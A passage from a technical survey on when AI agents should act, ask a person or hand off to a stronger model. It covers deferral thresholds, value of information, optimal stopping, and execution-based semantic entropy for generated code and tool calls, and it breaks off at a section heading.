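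*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. An agent whose scores are inflated by different amounts for deletions and messages could similarly use a separate threshold for each.

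Accurate probabilities can also be used to forecast errors without labels. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, because cases with a score near t are wrong with probability 1 − t. If raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 makes an agent defer on another 4% of requests, it avoids mistakes on about 4% × 0.225 = 0.9% of all requests.

The costs are uncertain too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume they are fixed and known, but acknowledge that in practice they may be neither. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the cost of an irreversible action in a longer task includes everything that follows from it, because an early mistake limits which corrections are possible later. An agent that archives the wrong invoices and then sends the accountant a report based on them does more harm than if it had only archived them.

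The burden of asking an expert can change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models human experts with a queue of cases. In this model, deferring is optimal when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and the length of the queue. With a fixed threshold, a busy expert would receive the same share of requests as an idle one.

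### Helpers who may also be wrong

The basic rule assumes that asking always leads to the right action. If the helper is right only with probability q, asking costs c_l + (1 − q)c_w, and the agent should act when

p ≥ q − c_l/c_w

With a perfect helper, q is 1 and this is Chow's rule. Suppose the cost ratio is 50 and the agent is 80% sure about the invoices, so acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the user answers correctly 99% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, so the agent should ask. If the only person available is a colleague who is also right 80% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 1 + 10 = 11, so the agent should act on its own choice. When both the agent and the helper are unreliable and a mistake is very costly, leaving the files alone until the user returns may be better than acting or asking.

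This approach is called learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to minimise the whole system's loss, which is the model's loss on cases it handles plus the helper's loss on cases it passes on. They prove that the reject option is a special case in which the helper's loss is constant, because a constant loss only adds to the fixed penalty for passing. In their medical example, the model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. For diseases the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases on more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

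Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if asking has no penalty and all mistakes are equally bad, the best system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Training a model first, then estimating its confidence and the expert's separately and comparing the two, works with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. It can fail for a simple model that can only draw a straight boundary. In the paper's example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Their method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and trains it on past examples of the expert's decisions.

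Most people who deploy an agent don't retrain the underlying model, so the useful part for them is the comparison of p and q. The value of q depends on what the agent is unsure about. The user knows whether "last month's invoices" refers to the printed date or the date of arrival, but may be unable to tell which files `2026-1*` selects. A stronger model is better at interpreting the pattern but doesn't know which date the user meant. An agent that separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action, as in Matsnev's procedure, has some basis for choosing whom to ask.

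### Answers that could change the choice

A clarifying question is useful only if the answer can lead the agent to a better action. The value of information measures this benefit as the expected cost of the best action now, minus the average expected cost of the best action after hearing the answer:

V = min_a E[cost(a)] − E_y[ min_a E[cost(a) | y] ]

Here a ranges over the actions and y over the possible answers. The agent should ask if V is greater than c_l. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user means the printed date and a 20% chance that the user means the date of arrival. Without an answer, the best choice is the printed date, which has an expected cost of 0.2c_w. A reliable answer reduces this cost to zero, so V = 0.2c_w. With c_l set to 1, V is 0.8 at a cost ratio of 4 and 10 at a ratio of 50, so the agent should ask only at the higher ratio. Chow's rule leads to the same decisions.

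V is zero when no answer could improve the outcome, as when the agent is undecided between eight commands that all archive the right files. V is also zero if the archive could be sorted by date or by supplier and the user would be equally happy with either. An execution-based comparison would put the two sort orders in separate groups, with up to 1 bit of entropy between them, but the agent would still have no reason to ask.

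An answer can also be informative but have no value, because it wouldn't change what the agent does. Suppose a colleague answers on the user's behalf and gets the date right 75% of the time. If the colleague says "printed", the agent becomes surer of its choice. If the colleague says "arrival", the probability of the printed date falls from 0.8 to 0.57, but the printed date is still more likely to be right. The agent would make the same choice after either answer, so V is zero. If the colleague were right 90% of the time, the answer "arrival" would change the agent's choice, and V would be 0.1c_w. That is enough to justify asking at a cost ratio of 50, but not at 4.

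Some rules for choosing questions measure information in bits. Lin and colleagues describe one that picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy over what the user may have meant, and asks it only if the reduction exceeds the cost of the interaction. Suppose the agent thinks the invoices are equally likely to be for a tax return or an audit. Asking which would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking about the date would remove only 0.72. If both purposes need the same files, the first question has no value, but a rule that counted every bit about the user's purpose would still rank it higher. Only differences that affect the right action should count, as with grouping by effect.

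In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. They argue that fixed confidence thresholds need tuning for each task and don't account for the stakes. Their method has no threshold to tune, but it still has to put the user's effort and the consequences of a mistake on the same scale, and people may disagree about how to weigh one against the other.

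The same calculation applies to checks the agent can make without interrupting anyone, such as listing the files that a pattern matches. When a check and a question would resolve the same uncertainty, the check is usually the better choice.

### Waiting for more evidence during a run

So far the agent has faced a single choice between acting and asking. During a run, it can also continue for another step, see what happens and decide later. Deferral is then an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent chooses when to stop gathering evidence and accept a loss.

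Suppose a mistake costs 50, a question costs 1 and listing the files costs 0.05. The agent starts with a confidence of 0.8. After the listing, its confidence will rise to 0.99 with probability 0.8 or drop to 0.04 with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so the agent cannot expect the listing to make it more confident. Listing the files first is still useful because the agent can choose what to do based on the result. It can act if its confidence rises, at an expected cost of 0.5, and ask if its confidence drops, at a cost of 1. This plan has an expected cost of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65, compared with 1 for asking at once and 10 for acting at once.

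Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the general case for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The small model writes an answer in T steps, and each step gives some evidence about whether the finished answer will be right. B_t is the probability of success given the evidence up to step t. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ and a wrong final answer costs L. The stronger model is right with probability q, so handing over always has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. The lowest expected cost from step t onwards, V_t, is the smaller of the costs of handing over and continuing:

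V_t(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) | B_t = b] }

At the last step, the agent either hands over or gives its answer, and answering has an expected loss of (1 − b)L. We can then solve the problem by working backwards from that step.

Shaikh proves that under the best policy, each step has a threshold, and the agent hands over whenever B_t is at or below it. The cost of handing over is the same whatever the agent believes, while the expected cost of continuing never rises as the probability of success rises, so the two costs cross at most once. At the last step, the threshold is q − γ/L, the same as in the rule for an imperfect helper. Earlier thresholds can be higher or lower, because handing over early avoids the cost of the remaining steps but waiting gives the agent a chance to learn more.

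The proof assumes that the evidence from different steps is independent once we know whether the answer will be right. It also assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every task, that a handover is final, and that the costs and number of steps are known. Shaikh points out that evidence from real models is correlated across steps. Treating it as independent counts the same evidence more than once and makes the estimate too confident.

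In Shaikh's simulation, which satisfied these assumptions, answers had 40 steps and the small model succeeded on 60% of tasks. The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when the threshold rose to 0.75. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% of answers right. A simpler rule compared handing over now only with finishing alone, ignoring the option of handing over later. Its threshold started at 0.83, above the small model's initial 0.60 chance of success, so it handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step. It used more computation and got 93.4% right. Yet a single constant threshold, tuned for the simulation, got 95.8% right with the same computation as the best policy, so most of the benefit came from avoiding premature handovers and little from varying the threshold.

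Errors in the estimated probability did more damage. When 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail produced evidence typical of success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%, even though more help was needed. Shaikh proves that, for the simpler rule, the extra cost of using an estimated probability is at most L times its average distance from the true one. In practice, improving the estimate should come before refining the thresholds.

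A small test with real models supports part of this account. Shaikh had a small coding model attempt 257 programming tasks, with a larger model from the same family as the helper. A constant threshold applied while the small model was writing reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than a rule that waited for the finished program. Shaikh did not test the step-by-step thresholds. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, which contradicts the assumption of an equally reliable helper.

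In Shaikh's model, waiting only uses more computation, since nothing happens until the answer is complete. An agent, however, changes files and sends messages as it works, and its next step may be irreversible. Lin and colleagues note that deferring is most valuable before such a step, so a warning must be early as well as accurate. In the invoice example, the agent should wait for the file listing but resolve its uncertainty before it deletes anything. *ReDAct* (2026) addresses the build-up of errors by letting a small model pass individual actions to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty is high. The small model can then resume the task.

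### Risk of failure or gain from intervening

All of these rules can be stated in terms of risk, but what the agent needs to know is whether deferring would improve matters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the usual practice of intervening when the risk of failure crosses a threshold is aimed at the wrong quantity. They define the gain from an intervention i after a history h as

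τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

where each Q is the expected result of that choice, costs included. Imagine two runs that each have an 82% risk of failure. In one, the agent has chosen a bad command but not yet run it, and a stronger model could put things right. In the other, it has already destroyed the only copy of the invoices. A handover is worthwhile in the first run and wasted in the second, where the best choice is to stop. No threshold on risk can treat the two runs differently.

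Better calibration cannot solve this, because it usually leaves the cases in the same order. A threshold can then only split them in the same ways as before. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the resulting decisions. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together across the whole range of scores.

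To measure what each choice would have achieved, the researchers replayed runs up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over and quitting from the same state. They trained two predictors on the results, using the same inputs, learning method and threshold-setting procedure. One predicted failure, and the other predicted the result of intervening. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available choice, was 0.513 with the failure predictor and 0.094 with the intervention predictor. The helper was an idealised expert, which makes interventions more valuable than they would usually be.

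The advantage persisted with a real helper, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 300 new household tasks. A controller that intervened according to predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. One trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better handovers from the benefit of quitting at better times. The advantage was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. On one of those sets, it was indistinguishable from zero.

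Intervening can even do harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a second language model interrupted agents with corrections during their runs. This consistently made results worse, sometimes much worse, where the agents usually succeeded. It could help where they usually failed, but only by about one to three percentage points, even with ideal predictions of failure. Suppose an interruption rescues 30% of runs that would have failed and spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded. If f is the chance that a run would fail without interruption, interrupting changes the success rate by 0.3f − 0.1(1 − f), which is positive only when f is above 25%. If it rescued 10% and spoiled 30%, f would have to be above 75%. The right risk threshold for interrupting therefore depends on how the agent responds to interruption, which a calibration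 test does not measure.

In the notation used for helpers, the gain from deferring is (q − p)c_w − c_l. If q and the costs are the same in every case, the gain falls as p rises, so ranking cases by risk also ranks them by gain, and a threshold on p gives the best decisions. Lin and colleagues make the same point about Chow's rule, where the only alternative to acting has a fixed payoff. Zhang and colleagues accept that the probability of failure is sufficient if the intervention always succeeds.

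The two rules diverge when tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for the helper. At a cost ratio of 50, an agent with p = 0.7 gains 11.5 by deferring to a helper with q = 0.95. An agent with p = 0.2 loses 1 by deferring to a helper that is no better, even though it is much more likely to be wrong. When the agent can ask the user what a request means just before an irreversible action, q is usually close to 1, so a calibrated probability of being right may be all the agent needs. Before handing a half-finished run to another model, the agent also needs to estimate whether that model can still complete the task.

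## Tests on generated code grouped by what it does

Every deferral rule starts from an estimate of how likely an action is to be right. Generated code provides the clearest test of whether grouping programs by what they do improves that estimate, because researchers can run a program as often as they like and check it against tests with known answers.

Grouping by execution began as a way to choose between programs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, ran its candidates on generated inputs, grouped those with the same outputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Uncertainty research uses the same kind of groups to decide whether to trust any of the programs. The usual procedure has five steps:

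1. Sample several programs for the same description, typically between five and twelve.
2. Run every program on the same inputs and record what comes out. This list of outputs is the program's execution signature. A crash counts as an output, labelled with the type of error.
3. Put programs with identical signatures in the same group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the samples as its probability.
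5. Run the program that the user would receive on hidden correctness tests. Over many problems, measure how well low entropy predicts a pass.

The first four steps need inputs but no correct outputs, so an agent could carry them out during a task. Researchers use the fifth to check whether the score works.

### Five programs and three inputs

An agent archiving last month's invoices might need a function that takes a month's number, m, and returns the previous month's number. Suppose the agent samples five versions of this function and runs them on December, June and January.

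| Program returns | m = 12 | m = 6 | m = 1 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `12 if m == 1 else m - 1` | 11 | 5 | 12 | A |
| `(m - 2) % 12 + 1` | 11 | 5 | 12 | A |
| `m - 1 or 12` | 11 | 5 | 12 | A |
| `m - 1` | 11 | 5 | 0 | B |
| `(m - 1) % 12 + 1` | 12 | 6 | 1 | C |

Group A has a share of 0.6, and B and C have 0.2 each. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if the five texts counted as five different answers. Only the programs in group A would pass a hidden test of all twelve months.

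### Grouping by behaviour and grouping by wording

Sharma and David sampled five programs for each Python problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and used symbolic execution to group them by behavior. For GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the correlation on easy problems between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56, where −1 would be perfect. Weighting the samples by token probability added little, since the correlation was −0.51 when every sample counted equally. Grouping the same model's programs with software that compares sentences gave a correlation of −0.04.

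Two details of the method are questionable. It treated two programs as the same if ten seconds of analysis found no input on which they differed, so it tended to group together programs that are hard to analyse. The formula also sums −log p over the groups without weighting each term by p, so a very unlikely group can dominate the score.

Sharma and David also tried an abstention rule, which rejects a program if the uncertainty is above a threshold. On a set of problems balanced by removing some of the failures, 81% of the rule's decisions were right, compared with 37% for a rule based on the program's own probability. The paper reports that wrongly accepted programs made up 0.01% of cases, but even one case in the full benchmark of 831 problems would be 0.12%. The 0.01 is probably a fraction that should have been written as 1%, which would also make the reported shares add up to about 100%.

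Bouchard and colleagues ran a larger test of five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in three programming languages. For each problem they took one main answer and ten samples. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups with the same behaviour | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Entropy over groups formed by textual entailment | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
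| Sequence likelihood, averaged over length | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Similarity of text and syntax | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not tested |

Entropy based on textual entailment performed about as well as guessing because the entailment model put all eleven programs in one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems.

In this study, a language model judge grouped the programs by behaviour without running them. When the researchers ran a selection of the programs, they confirmed between 93% and 97% of the groups with several members. But for Python and Java, they had instructed the judge to overlook "minor variations in edge case handling". A judge that followed this instruction could group `m - 1`, which fails only in January, with the three correct programs.

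The lower scores for Java may be due more to the problems than to the language. The Java problems were translated from MBPP, a set of short, basic Python exercises. He and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-4o-mini's programs for the original Python problems, compared with 0.84 on LiveCodeBench.

Wei and colleagues compared grouping methods on Python programs from several models. Grouping programs by whether they gave identical outputs on generated inputs produced the strongest correlation with correctness. Symbolic execution, which is more rigorous in principle, did much worse. It often ran out of time on complex programs, and it explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length.

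The formula applied to the groups matters far less than the grouping. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, counting the groups gave almost the same AUROC as computing their entropy. Wei and colleagues found that replacing token probabilities with shares of the samples changed the correlation by less than 0.01.

### How differently the programs behave

Groups B and C contribute equally to the entropy, although `m - 1` is wrong for one of the three inputs and `(m - 1) % 12 + 1` is wrong for all three. The distance-aware score of He and colleagues, the sum of pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ over pairs of groups, is 0.20 here. They also propose a version that uses only the other groups' distances from the program the user would receive. If that program comes from group A, the score is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.27. If it is `m - 1`, the score is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40, while the entropy is 1.37 bits in both cases.

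This second version suits an agent, which has to judge one particular action. But the share of the chosen program's group, 0.6 or 0.2, also distinguishes the two cases, and it did about as well as entropy in Bouchard and colleagues' Python tests.

With ten samples and ten inputs per problem, the second distance-aware score reached an AUROC of 0.81–0.84 on LiveCodeBench for four models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.5. He and colleagues obtained 0.61–0.69 for semantic entropy with groups formed by a judge. Most of that gap seems to come from the grouping rather than the distances, because a score that appears to be ordinary entropy over the groups formed by execution did almost as well. When He and colleagues tested different time limits with GPT-4o-mini, that score reached 0.824 at the usual limit, compared with 0.826 for the first distance-aware score and 0.844 for the second.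 Groups formed by a judge don't always do worse, since Bouchard and colleagues got 0.86 with them for GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark.

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. If no program crashes, this disagreement rate (0.40 in the example) is exactly twice the first distance-aware score, so the two must rank problems identically. Yet with GPT-4o-mini, He and colleagues report 0.83 for their own score and 0.53 for the disagreement rate. The gap must come from how each method handled crashes or from other implementation details.

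### When every sample makes the same mistake

Valentin and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate is at most twice the error rate, provided each input has only one right output. Under that condition, two programs can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, which is twice the error rate. In the example, a disagreement rate of 40% means that at least 20% of the outputs are wrong. The actual error rate is 4 out of 15, or 27%.

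Disagreement proves that there is an error, but the samples can also agree on a wrong answer. If all five samples were `m - 1`, the entropy and the disagreement rate would both be zero, but the agent would still look for invoices from month 0 every January.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per problem. Among problems where at least one program was wrong, the programs disagreed in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In the remaining third, the programs all agreed, so the model appeared certain despite the error. On MBPP, 30% of all outputs were wrong, and 19% were still wrong on problems where the programs all agreed.

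With GPT-4o, taking 50 samples instead of 10 raised the detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81% but used five times the compute. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common, increased the rate from 54% to 81% with almost no extra compute. Neither change could reveal an error that the model makes every time. Some undetected errors may also be misunderstandings of the problem, since the researchers acknowledge that problem descriptions can be ambiguous.

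Wei and colleagues measured how often samples share a mistake. They sampled six programs per problem from each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, and looked at easy contest problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five programs had the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. In one problem, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that went through a list in different ways but left out the same elements when counting steps, so their entropy was zero.

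Samples can also disagree while sharing a fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined failing programs by hand and found that many programs that failed different tests had the same underlying problem. For one puzzle about how values are connected on a grid, several programs looked only at totals such as the size of the grid. An uncertainty score based on disagreement can detect such a fault when it leads to varied outputs, but not when the programs fail in the same way on the same inputs.

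### Mixing samples from several models

The same paper found that faults tend to concentrate within particular models, which is a reason to draw samples from more than one. Wei and colleagues do this with ensemble semantic entropy. They calculate the share of each model's samples that falls in each group, average those shares across models, and compute the entropy of the result. This pooled entropy equals the average of the models' entropies plus a term for the disagreement between models. If one model always writes `m - 1` and another always writes a correct program, each has an entropy of zero, but the pooled entropy is 1 bit. If both always write `m - 1`, the pooled entropy is zero even though both are wrong.

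When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each of the two small models instead of six from one, the share of problems with at least five programs in one wrong group fell to 6%. Mixing also improved abstention. The researchers set the threshold so that the rule accepted 5% of wrong programs and measured how many right ones it accepted, with twelve samples in every case:

| Main model | Partner | Right programs accepted, main model alone | Right programs accepted, both models |
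|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40% | 60% |

Part of the improvement may come from better programs rather than better uncertainty estimates. The rule returns a program from the largest pooled group, so adding a partner also changes which program the estimate applies to.

The correlation with correctness strengthened most when the two models came from different families. It went from −0.67 to −0.74 when Qwen3-8B was paired with GLM4-9B, but only from −0.69 to −0.70 when Qwen3-14B was paired with a smaller model from its own family. It did not improve when the larger gpt-oss-120B was paired with a model from its own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which did not study code specifically, found that models share more errors if they are individually accurate or come from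 the same developer. Ensembles may therefore help less as models improve.

Wei and colleagues also used the score to decide when to defer to a stronger model. Two smaller models wrote ten programs between them and revised any that failed a few public tests. If too few passed, or those that passed behaved too differently from one another, the problem went to a larger model. This performed as well as scaling up a single model's attempts and used 65% less computation. The rule combined test results with entropy, so entropy accounts for only part of the result.

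### Using doubt to trigger another attempt

Having the same model try again is a less resource-intensive response to uncertainty. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* on three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. To avoid repeated sampling, they trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its semantic entropy would be high. If the prediction was above a threshold, the model rewrote its program until the prediction fell below it, with at most five attempts.

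This reduced accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. In the sixth, the weakest model on the harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 18% to 24%. Individual results are uncertain because one benchmark had only 31 test problems, so a 3-point drop there amounts to one problem.

Rewriting until the program passed the benchmark's tests raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 6 to 26 points. The comparison favors this method because passing those tests is also the study's definition of a correct program. The gains show how much a reliable check can help, but an agent rarely has one that complete.

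The classifier's predictions correlated only weakly with correctness, so many rewrites replaced programs that had been right. A more accurate estimate of entropy would solve only part of the problem. Each rewrite replaced the program built from the model's most likely tokens with a random sample, and the loop stopped when the model's estimated uncertainty was low, which can also happen when the model makes the same mistake consistently. The experiment is evidence against using uncertainty to decide when an equally fallible model should try again, but it did not test using uncertainty to decide when to hand the problem to a person or a stronger model.

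### Where the test inputs come from

Running programs can reveal differences between them only on the inputs tested. If the three test months were drawn at random, they would miss January 75% of the time. When they did, `m - 1` would be grouped with the correct programs, giving that group a share of 0.8. The entropy would fall from 1.37 to 0.72 bits, and the agent might choose `m - 1` because it belongs to the majority group.

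Invalid inputs cause the opposite error. An automatic generator might try month 0, which doesn't exist. The first and third programs in the table would return −1 and the second would return 11, so they would be put in different groups even though all three are equally correct for every real month.

Valentin et al. and He et al. both generated test inputs by randomly altering the benchmark's own, a technique known as fuzzing. An agent writing new code has no benchmark inputs to alter. When He et al. generated inputs from only the function's interface and the problem description, AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The largest fall on any benchmark was 0.09, so the method still worked, but published results based on benchmark inputs somewhat overstate how well it would work for agents.

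Adding more inputs of the same kind helps little. On a sample of 50 problems, He and colleagues saw no measurable gain from using 1,000 inputs instead of 10. The inputs have to differ in ways that expose failures. In one problem from the study of failure independence, many programs used a slow method and failed only on large inputs, so testing them on a thousand small inputs would not have revealed the problem.

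Wei and colleagues had a language model write the test inputs, so no benchmark is needed. But Bouchard and colleagues warn that generated tests can follow the same patterns as the model's solutions. If the model's function omits the January case, its tests may omit it too. This is less likely if the tests come from a different model, or from a fuzzing tool that searches for unexplored paths through the code.

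When the correct outputs are known, generated tests can also supply the labelled cases needed to set a threshold. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, count a program as correct if its test results show, with high confidence, that it is right on at least a chosen share of inputs. They then set the threshold to limit the error rate among the programs the system delivers.

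### Code that changes files or has several right answers

Most of these studies used functions that take a value and return another. A function that moves invoices may return nothing. A signature made only of returned values would then be the same for every version, and the entropy would be zero. The signature has to include the resulting files, and each program must start from a fresh copy of the folder.

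Random or time-dependent output puts even identical programs in separate groups. If a problem description allows several right answers, programs can disagree without any of them being wrong. Wei and colleagues avoided this by studying only problems with a single correct behaviour.

Because of these problems, He and colleagues grouped programs for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 larger Python tasks, by conditions of the specification. Even so, AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.67, compared with 0.84 on contest problems. Grouping by conditions also requires a statement of what the code must achieve, which a contest problem provides but a request to archive last month's invoices largely leaves out.

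## Tests on tool calls and on whole agent runs

Grouping generated code by behaviour helped so much because programs that do the same thing can look very different. Tool calls vary much less. The agent picks a function from a list and fills in named arguments, so two correct calls often have the same text. Whole runs vary the most, since an agent can reach the same result through many different sequences of steps. For single calls, entropy over groups has no clear advantage over a score that needs only one sample. For whole runs, agreement between repeated attempts is often the best predictor of success, though by a small and uncertain margin.

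### One call, sampled ten times

Ye and colleagues tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley function-calling tasks. In the easiest requests, the model has one function and must call it once with the right arguments. In the rest, it must choose between several functions, make several calls, or both. For each request, they had the model write a call by always picking the most likely token, then checked whether the call's syntax tree matched a reference answer. They also drew ten random samples to compute the entropy. They left out the 3.4% of outputs that were not valid calls, because these cannot run and so cannot do harm.

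Suppose the agent archives the invoices with this call:

- `move_files(pattern="2026-11*", folder="archive")`

Grouping by syntax tree ignores the order of named arguments and the style of quotation marks, so it merges this call with one that gives the folder first. It rightly keeps a call with `"2026-1*"` separate. It also separates a call that writes the folder as `"./archive"`, even though it is the same folder.

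The table gives averages over the eight models. The third column adds requests that no available function could satisfy, so any call is a mistake. The last column covers the original 1,000 requests. It gives the share of the possible reduction in errors that each score achieved when used to reject up to 30% of calls. A value of 1 means the score rejected wrong calls first, and 0 means it did no better than random rejection.

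| Score | AUROC | AUROC with unanswerable requests | Share of possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Sequence likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Entropy over exact texts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Entropy over syntax trees | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Sequence likelihood ranked calls better than either form of entropy, with a fraction of the computation. Grouping calls by syntax tree worked modestly better than grouping them by exact text. Grouping by whether one text implies another reached only 0.60 for the one model tested, compared with 0.75 for exact text. As with generated code, the formula applied to the groups hardly mattered, because the largest group's share of the samples ranked calls about as well as entropy did.

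Sequence likelihood did better than syntax-tree entropy on average, but when Ye and colleagues compared the two scores model by model, the difference was statistically significant only in the tests that included unanswerable requests. In the last column, which is closer to how an agent would use the score, syntax-tree entropy was slightly better than plain sequence likelihood at finding errors among the calls that an agent would reject first.

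### Why the samples agree on a wrong call

The models gave most tokens in a tool call a probability near 1. The average was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general knowledge questions. Ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 groups for tool calls and 6.4 for the questions. Grouping therefore had less variation to remove in tool calls, and the samples contained fewer alternatives that might have revealed an error.

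In one example, a small model had to look up events in French history and the market value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. It added the argument `year=1882` to the second lookup, which doesn't accept one. All ten samples had the same meaning as this call and differed only in details such as the style of quotation marks. Grouping the samples correctly by meaning would therefore give an entropy of zero, even though the call was wrong.

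Sequence likelihood can show uncertainty that the entropy of ten samples does not. Suppose the model gives the faulty token a probability of 0.95 and is certain of all the others. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten samples contain the error, in which case the entropy is zero, the same as for a call with no uncertainty. The sequence likelihood is 0.95 regardless of the samples, so the call still ranks below one with a likelihood of 0.999. If the model gave the faulty token a probability of 0.999, neither score would be much use.

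Splitting probability among equivalent forms also distorts sequence likelihood less for tool calls, because the format allows only a few ways to write the same call.

### Counting only the tokens that decide something

A model can be uncertain about tokens that don't affect what a call does, such as whether to open a text value with a single or double quotation mark. Ye and colleagues wrote a short program that picks out the meaningful tokens, which determine whether to make a call, which function to use, which arguments to include and what values to give them, and how many calls and arguments there are. The program skips punctuation that the format requires and the rest of a function's name once the first token has determined the choice. For one of the models, 54% of tokens counted as meaningful.

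Restricting sequence likelihood to these tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but AUROC rose for some models and fell for others, and the effect was not statistically significant. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.147 to 0.091. Plain sequence likelihood had been too low compared with the models' actual accuracy because every uncertain quotation mark reduced the product, and leaving tokens out can only raise it.

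Labelled cases could correct the same fault without changing the tokens, so the restricted score is most useful when an agent has few labelled cases. The score also needs different rules for each tool-call format, though a language model given examples wrote a nearly equivalent program for a second format.

### More samples, a higher temperature and the gain from abstaining

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the sampling settings. Taking 30 samples instead of 10 raised the AUROC of syntax-tree entropy by 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples brought no further gain. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the AUROC by up to 0.04 without extra samples. Across all 1,000 requests, the higher temperature brought it to 0.78, matching sequence likelihood over meaningful tokens. Temperatures above 1.5 undid the gain, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09.

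The effect of temperature fits the explanation that ten ordinary samples miss the doubtful alternatives. Even with these changes, syntax-tree entropy performed worse than sequence likelihood when the test included unanswerable requests. It may still be the practical choice for the many commercial models that do not provide token probabilities.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy would improve if an agent held back the 30% of calls with the lowest likelihood over meaningful tokens. Accuracy on the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96% for the easiest requests and from 79% to 86% for the hardest. The gain was about ten percentage points when the unanswerable requests were included.

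For the hardest requests, an agent that never deferred would make 21 mistakes in every 100. If it deferred on 30, it would make about 10 mistakes in the other 70. The deferrals would prevent 11 mistakes and delay 19 calls that were already right. If every deferral led to the right call, deferring would be worthwhile whenever a mistake was more than about 2.7 times as bad as a deferral.

Over all the answerable requests, even the most confident tenth of calls were right only 97% of the time. On average, that is just below the 0.98 threshold for a high-stakes action with a cost ratio of 50.

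### Measuring agreement between runs

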